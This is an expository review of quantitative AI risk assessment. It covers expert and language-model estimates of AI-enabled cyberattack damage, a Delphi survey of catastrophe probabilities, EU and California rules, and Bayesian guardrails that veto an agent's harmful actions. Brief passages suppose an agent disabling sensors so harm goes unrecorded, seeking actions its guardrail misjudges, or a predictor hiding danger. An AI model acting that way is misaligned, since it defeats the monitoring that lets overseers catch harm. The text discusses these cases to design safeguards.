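Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine took part. They estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates in the role of five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

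### How far the experts and the language model agreed

The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the costs than about probabilities. Their disagreement about these quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every task.

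The researchers also tested whether experts whose guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, but it does not measure whether the group was right.

The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. In some cases, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the language model's estimate.

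Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. The probabilities agree well, but this may be partly because people and the model started from the same baseline figures and because a probability can't exceed 1. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the AI systems that supply the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A system that underestimates what AI can do for attackers would make AI look safer than it is.

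### Combining the answers

The modellers combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies them. For the ransomware scenario, 100,000 rounds with the language model's answers gave these most likely values, with 90% ranges in brackets:

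| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Victims who pay | 30% | 34% (12% to 63%) | 30% (12% to 62%) |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 ($192,000 to $1.1 million) | $625,000 ($223,000 to $1.3 million) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 ($279,000 to $1.8 million) | $761,000 ($381,000 to $1.5 million) |

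The most likely values change modestly, but the ranges are wide. The upper end for the number of groups is about 15 times the lower end, so this factor alone could change the total more than any left-to-right shift in the table.

AI at the October 2025 level raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and more capable AI raised it further. No single factor drove the increase in all seven. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down.

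Part of that reduction comes from the arithmetic. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with mean (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest values and *m* is the most likely one. A baseline of 10 attackers, with limits of 2 and 60, has a mean of 17. If the language model's estimate is 11, with limits of 8 and 15, the mean is about 11. The most likely number of attackers has risen, but the mean has fallen by a third because the range is narrower. Murray and colleagues report that the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, so the apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios deserves little trust.

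### How errors grow when factors multiply

The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI. If safeguards sometimes stopped them, the chance of getting past the safeguards would be a fifth factor. If each of the five factors were estimated at half its true value, the result would be too low by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. A true figure of $3.2 billion a year would then be calculated as $100 million.

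Independent errors partly cancel out. On a logarithmic scale the errors add instead of multiplying, and the typical size of a sum of *n* independent errors grows with √*n*. If each of five estimates is typically off by a factor of 2, their product is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 5. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, the product would be off by more than this in about a third of cases.

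The errors are unlikely to be independent. An expert who overestimates AI will probably do so for several factors, and Jackson and colleagues point out that AI abilities tend to improve together. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error in the product is about 15.

The simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time to preserve the disagreement between experts. Suppose half the panel thinks AI doubles each of five factors and the other half thinks it changes none of them. The simulation then gives a multiplier of either 32 or 1, with an average of 16.5. Mixing experts from factor to factor would give an average of only 7.6 and hide how much they disagree. Neither method can correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

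Comparing damage with and without AI is safer than estimating total damage, because some errors cancel. If the true number of criminal groups is 20 instead of 10 in both cases, both totals double and their ratio stays the same. But an error in the estimated effect of AI doesn't cancel, and that estimate has the least evidence behind it.

### What 272 experts thought about 24 risks

Other researchers ask experts about the final outcome directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds in late 2025.

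For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights. The experts did this once assuming no further AI-specific safety measures and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

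These were the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | No further measures | 95% interval for the average | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
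| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | at least 5% |

Without further measures, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical measures it was still at least 5% for all of them.

The intervals show how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not how far individuals disagree. An average of 21.5% could come from a panel where everyone says 21.5%, or from one where a fifth say 90% and the rest about 4%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts agreed most on the middle of the scale and disagreed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks without a historical record, such as dangerous capabilities, than about those with one, such as cybercrime.

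The figures also can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But an AI system that helps somebody build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers could make many of the other risks worse. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about that.

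The severity scale contains hazard weights too. It puts a million deaths and $100 billion at the same level, which implies $100,000 per death. At the border between substantial and severe, about 100 casualties or $100 million, the figure is $1 million per casualty. The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent, so a 21% chance of catastrophe can't be read as a 21% chance of a million deaths.

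The choice of experts may have raised the estimates. Some participants nominated themselves, and each rated only risks within their own expertise, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. Earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used stricter definitions of catastrophe, one of which required about 800 million deaths. The different definitions make it impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the choice of people.

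### Bands, scenarios and networks

Even people who want numbers disagree about how precise to make them. Murray and colleagues summarise a coarse method that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025. The analyst multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The analyst then assigns each scenario to a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, which together give one of ten risk levels.

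Broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they can't show whether a risk close to a limit falls below it. If each of the three probabilities lies between 1% and 10%, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand, so an analyst couldn't tell whether it meets a limit of one in 100,000.

SaferAI's scenario models are more precise about a few chosen paths. They show which step limits the attacker, and so where a defence would help most. Their weakness is that they cover few of the possible attacks. The modellers counted about 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, but modelled only nine scenarios. They also assumed that an attacker has no chance of succeeding by a route they did not model. Jackson and colleagues report that such models may therefore work mainly as lower bounds on the total risk.

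*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by several of the same researchers, proposes using Bayesian networks to decide whether a cyber risk has crossed a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a probability for every combination of its causes' values. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and the analyst can update it when new evidence arrives.

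It can also represent shared causes. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps with probability 0.9, while the rest pass each with probability 0.1. The average for each step is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The true chance of passing both is 0.41, because the attackers who pass the first step are mostly skilled.

SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks, and SaferAI deals with this problem by asking experts for the chance of passing each step given success in the one before. In the example, that chance is 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the right answer. But the expert has to realise that most of the weaker attackers have already failed at the earlier step.

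A fuller network needs far more numbers. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and no panel could estimate that many carefully. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as companies improving their defences after an attack and attackers then changing their methods.

### Whether it helps to use numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that a number can be checked in a way that a phrase can't. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the recorded damage hardly changes, something in the model is wrong. A prediction that AI will increase damage "significantly" would be consistent with almost any outcome. Numbers also show where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk serious may find that they agree on an attack's chance of success but differ by a factor of 20 on the number of attackers.

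Checking is harder in practice. In the surveys that the cyber models use, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another. A tenfold effect of AI would stand out against such swings, but a twofold effect might not. As more attackers use AI, it also becomes harder to estimate what attacks would have cost without it.

Nobody can check a model's total risk estimate for the worst outcomes in advance. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that the disasters that would validate a model are the ones it is supposed to help prevent. They suggest validating parts of a model instead. For example, an uplift study measures how well novices do a task with and without AI, and researchers can compare the result with experts' estimate for that step. This can correct one factor, but only for AI systems that exist at the time of the study.

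The objection about open-ended failures is harder to answer. Analysts can list the pumps and valves of a reactor, yet they still missed important paths to an accident. General-purpose AI has no comparable list of parts, and people keep finding new uses for it. Adding detail to a risk model doesn't solve this, and it may give a false sense of accuracy if the added numbers are guesses.

One reply is to build several models on different assumptions and compare them. Their estimates of annual damage may differ, but they may all predict that one defence prevents more harm than another, which is enough to choose between the defences. This is a good argument for using the models to set priorities, but it doesn't justify using them to show that a system is below a risk limit, which requires an upper bound on the total damage. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact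 figures for now.

### What the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 require

Regulators have begun to ask for such assessments before there is an agreed way to do them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the most advanced models, and companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, it calls for signatories to model the paths by which their systems could cause large-scale harm and to estimate the risk. The methods should be "state of the art", but the code doesn't define the term, and the researchers found no consensus on what it means.

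California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and protective measures. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Those figures are far lower than the million deaths and $100 billion in the Delphi study. They also imply a different hazard weight, with one death equivalent to $20 million of damage instead of $100,000.

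SB 53 therefore defines how severe an outcome has to be, but neither it nor the Code sets a maximum probability for that outcome. A probabilistic safety specification needs both, so developers have to set the maximum probability themselves and choose a method for checking that they meet it.

The choice of estimation method could decide whether an AI system meets a safety limit. A developer might set its own limit at $1 billion of expected damage a year. If a human panel estimates $2 billion and a language model estimates $200 million, a tenfold gap like the one in SaferAI's comparison, the system passes only if the developer uses the language model's estimate. Without a definition of "state of the art", the developer could defend either choice.

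## A Bayesian bound on harm from an AI agent

A developer who can choose between two risk estimates can choose the one that lets the system pass. Some researchers want to leave less to choice. A computer would infer the probabilities from data and check each action of an AI system before the system takes it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each design adds three things to the AI itself:

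- A world model predicts what will happen if the AI produces a given output.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier proves or calculates a limit on how likely the AI is to violate the specification, provided the world model is right.

The dressing robot's Markov chain, its 10% rule and a model checker are a very small version of the same arrangement.

### Where the probabilities and the definition of harm come from

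Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to write the world model by hand where the surroundings are simple or controllable, as they already do for some aircraft controllers. Nobody can do that for the world economy, so they would let machine learning produce the model there, for example by having a language model write it as a program for human experts to audit. Another option is Bayesian inference, which keeps many possible models and gives each a probability. For human behaviour, they suggest listing what people might do without assigning probabilities, much as an interval MDP allows any value within its limits.

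The definition of harm should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people would ideally settle by collective deliberation. Somebody then has to make it precise, for example with hand-written rules for narrow properties, or with logical formulas in which neural networks recognise hard-to-define concepts. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may work well until a capable AI starts optimising against it.

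### Many theories instead of one model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a verifier for the case where nobody knows which world model is right. Each candidate model, called a theory, starts with a prior probability. After each observation, the computer multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that theory gave to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives each theory's posterior probability.

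Each theory also predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. A guardrail, a program that can veto actions, compares such predictions with a threshold. The researchers look for the theory that gives the highest probability of harm among those that are still plausible. If the guardrail instead averaged the predictions, weighted by the posteriors, a correct theory with a low posterior would have little effect on the result. If it used the highest prediction from any theory, it would veto almost everything, because some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost any action.

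### The bound for independent data

The first bound makes four assumptions:

1. The observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.
2. The theories are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
3. The true theory is among them and has a prior above zero.
4. No two theories make identical predictions about the observations.

For each action, the guardrail multiplies every theory's posterior by its predicted probability of harm and picks the theory with the largest product. After some finite number of observations, the harm probability under the chosen theory is always at least as high as the true probability. This is because, with enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so another theory can be chosen only if it predicts more harm.

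The theorem doesn't give the number of observations required. The designers of a guardrail that relies on it therefore can't know whether the guardrail has enough observations, unless they make further assumptions about how fast the posteriors converge.

### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations aren't independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. The second bound drops assumptions 1 and 4. It keeps the countable list of theories and the positive prior on the true one, and adds technical conditions that ensure each theory defines probability densities over sequences of observations.

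The designers first choose δ, the highest probability of the bound failing that they will accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the prior is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% probability that the posterior never falls below 0.01. The proof relies on the fact that the inverse of this posterior never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a price has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever growing twentyfold, which corresponds to the posterior falling to a twentieth of its prior.

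The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior and makes a shortlist. Theory *i* is on it if:

*P*(*i*) ≥ *α* × (sum of the posteriors of theory *i* and every theory ranked above it)

If *α* is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then the true theory is on the shortlist at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the true harm probability of any action is no higher than the highest probability predicted by a theory on the shortlist.

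How small *α* must be depends on the prior probability of the true theory, but nobody knows which theory is true. With *α* at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, the guarantee applies only if the true theory had a prior above 20%, and at most four theories can have a prior that high.

### One action and two theories

Suppose only two theories remain. Theory A has a posterior of 0.99 and gives an action a 0.001 probability of harm. Theory B has a posterior of 0.01 and gives it 0.5. The guardrail blocks anything above 0.01, and *α* is 0.01. B has exactly 1% of the total, so it just makes the shortlist. The second column of figures shows what happens if the designers had given B a tenth of its prior odds:

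| | Original prior | B's prior odds cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior of B | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Average harm probability | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Harm under the theory with the largest product | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Highest harm on the shortlist | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The average allows the action in both cases. Both cautious rules block it with the original prior and allow it after the cut. If B is true, the action has a 50% chance of causing harm, and under the cautious rules the choice of prior alone determines whether the guardrail blocks it.

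More data usually corrects a bad prior, but only if the theories make different predictions about something the agent observes. If A and B differ only in what they predict for an action that nobody has tried, their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds however much other data arrives. Trying the action would show which theory is right, but the guardrail is meant to prevent the agent from trying it.

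### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average reward of each arm depends on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a theory, and all have the same prior. The machine explodes and ends the game if a single reward exceeds a set level. An agent that seeks high rewards therefore also risks an explosion, as a company's AI might risk harm if profit conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games per setting.

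With *α* near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk raised the reward up to a point, but with a threshold of 0.1, so many games ended early that the reward began to fall. For middling values of *α*, the shortlist performed much like simple averaging, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as cautious as a shortlist with a low *α*.

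To guarantee the bound with 95% probability in this game, *α* would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is so small that the bound would be nearly useless. At larger values of *α*, the bound held much more often in practice than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. When an action's true probability of harm was 0.5, a guardrail with a large *α* usually underestimated it.

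Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The experiment's conditions favored the method in three ways: the true theory was always on the list, harm had an exact definition, and the computer could calculate the posteriors exactly. The main objections concern systems that lack these advantages.

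### If none of the theories is true

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that the bound guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing from the list of theories considered or has no prior weight. Checking that the list contains an adequate theory would require showing that the system's model of the world is good enough, which is most of the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

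In an example from the 2024 paper, a coin is fair, but only two theories have any prior weight, for instance that it lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time. Whenever tails lead by three, the second theory is 729 times as probable as the first. The lead keeps changing sides, so the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other. If heads means harm, *α* is 0.01 and tails lead by three, the shortlist contains only the second theory, and the guardrail reports a 10% risk when the true risk is 50%.

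The critique's claim that nothing at all survives goes slightly too far. Bengio and colleagues point out that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, meaning those that best predict the observations. But a theory can predict the observations very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster, so the critique is right about the bound on harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. The first point is fair, but the second shows only that a good model could exist, and the verifier may not have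 it. Small errors also add up, as they did for the shuttle. If the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, confidence in a proved property falls to 37% after 1,000 steps.

The newest reply is to make the list of theories enormous. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow any causal model, of any length, that can be written in natural language, mathematics or computer code. Every model gets a positive prior probability, which falls exponentially with the model's length. The approach still requires a correct model to be on the list, but this is easier to believe because the list would include every known scientific model.

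The drawback of such a prior is that the 2024 bound then needs a very small *α*. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a true theory 1,000 bits long starts at about 10⁻³⁰¹, and *α* has to be smaller still. Data can make up for this surprisingly fast. A simple rival that gives every observation half the probability that the true theory does would drop off the shortlist after about 2,000 observations. But a theory that agrees with all the data and predicts disaster from some untried, harmless action could stay on the shortlist indefinitely. The 2024 paper lists this overcaution as an open problem and suggests that a human mentor could demonstrate safe actions.

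### Harm and recorded harm

The bound treats harm as a yes-or-no event to which every theory assigns a probability. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the system's sensors record harm. While the sensors work, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data favours the right one. If an agent disables a sensor and harm goes unrecorded, the new data favour the wrong theory, because it predicted that no harm would be recorded.

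Bengio and colleagues have a partial remedy. If *α* is small enough, both theories stay on the shortlist until the first failure. The correct theory can then lead the guardrail to block the first attempt at tampering, but only if somebody included tampering in the definition of harm.

Another of the paper's open problems is how to turn a phrase such as "serious harm" into an event with a probability. The plan is to keep several interpretations and give each a probability. The 2026 paper adds a way of labelling the training data that separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system doesn't treat popular claims as facts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the right answer to moral questions. More data about the world won't necessarily settle a disagreement about whether an outcome is harmful.

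### When a neural network estimates the posterior

No computer can calculate exact posteriors over so many theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them. In the two-theory example, a network that estimated B's posterior as 0.002 instead of 0.01 would drop B from the shortlist and allow the action. The agent might also learn to look for actions whose risk the network underestimates.

Bengio replies in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can converge to the true posteriors as computing power grows, without endless data. More powerful computers would then make the guardrail safer, but engineers can't work out from this how wrong today's network is. The 2026 paper recommends safety margins and withholding an answer when the error may be large, and leaves the size of the error to future work.

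That paper also changes what the guarantee covers. It concerns Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio co-leads. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the case for the design. The system only predicts, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. Training could nevertheless produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. The paper bounds the probability of this by *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random ones with the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

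Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is modest because training does not reward harm. Both arguments are plausible, but neither number comes from a measurement. If *C* were a million, the bound would weaken to one in 1,000 for the same *R*.

The 2026 guarantee also measures harm by the posterior, whereas the 2024 bound limits harm under the true theory. The 2026 guarantee does not cover honest mistakes from too little data, misuse, or deliberately misleading queries. In the two-theory example, a perfectly honest predictor reports the average, 0.006, even if B is true. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

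### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical attempt described here is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched and first directed. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, backed it with £59 million. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for applications.

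ARIA then cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

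The first applications are now in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round for systems that control physical processes, but the existing projects will run to their end.

ARIA cites the speed of AI progress as the reason for the change, which also makes the numbers easier to obtain. A proof that a program never reads outside its allotted memory requires assumptions about the hardware but hardly any probabilities. A guarantee about a drug supply chain requires estimates of how often deliveries fail and how people respond. One of the earlier teams interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while modelling such chains.

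The harder inputs still need research. Ammann wants models that can express both probabilities and uncertainty that can't be expressed as probabilities, and specifications that limit the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. The programme, which ends in 2027, has not yet settled how the people affected should agree on an acceptable level of risk.
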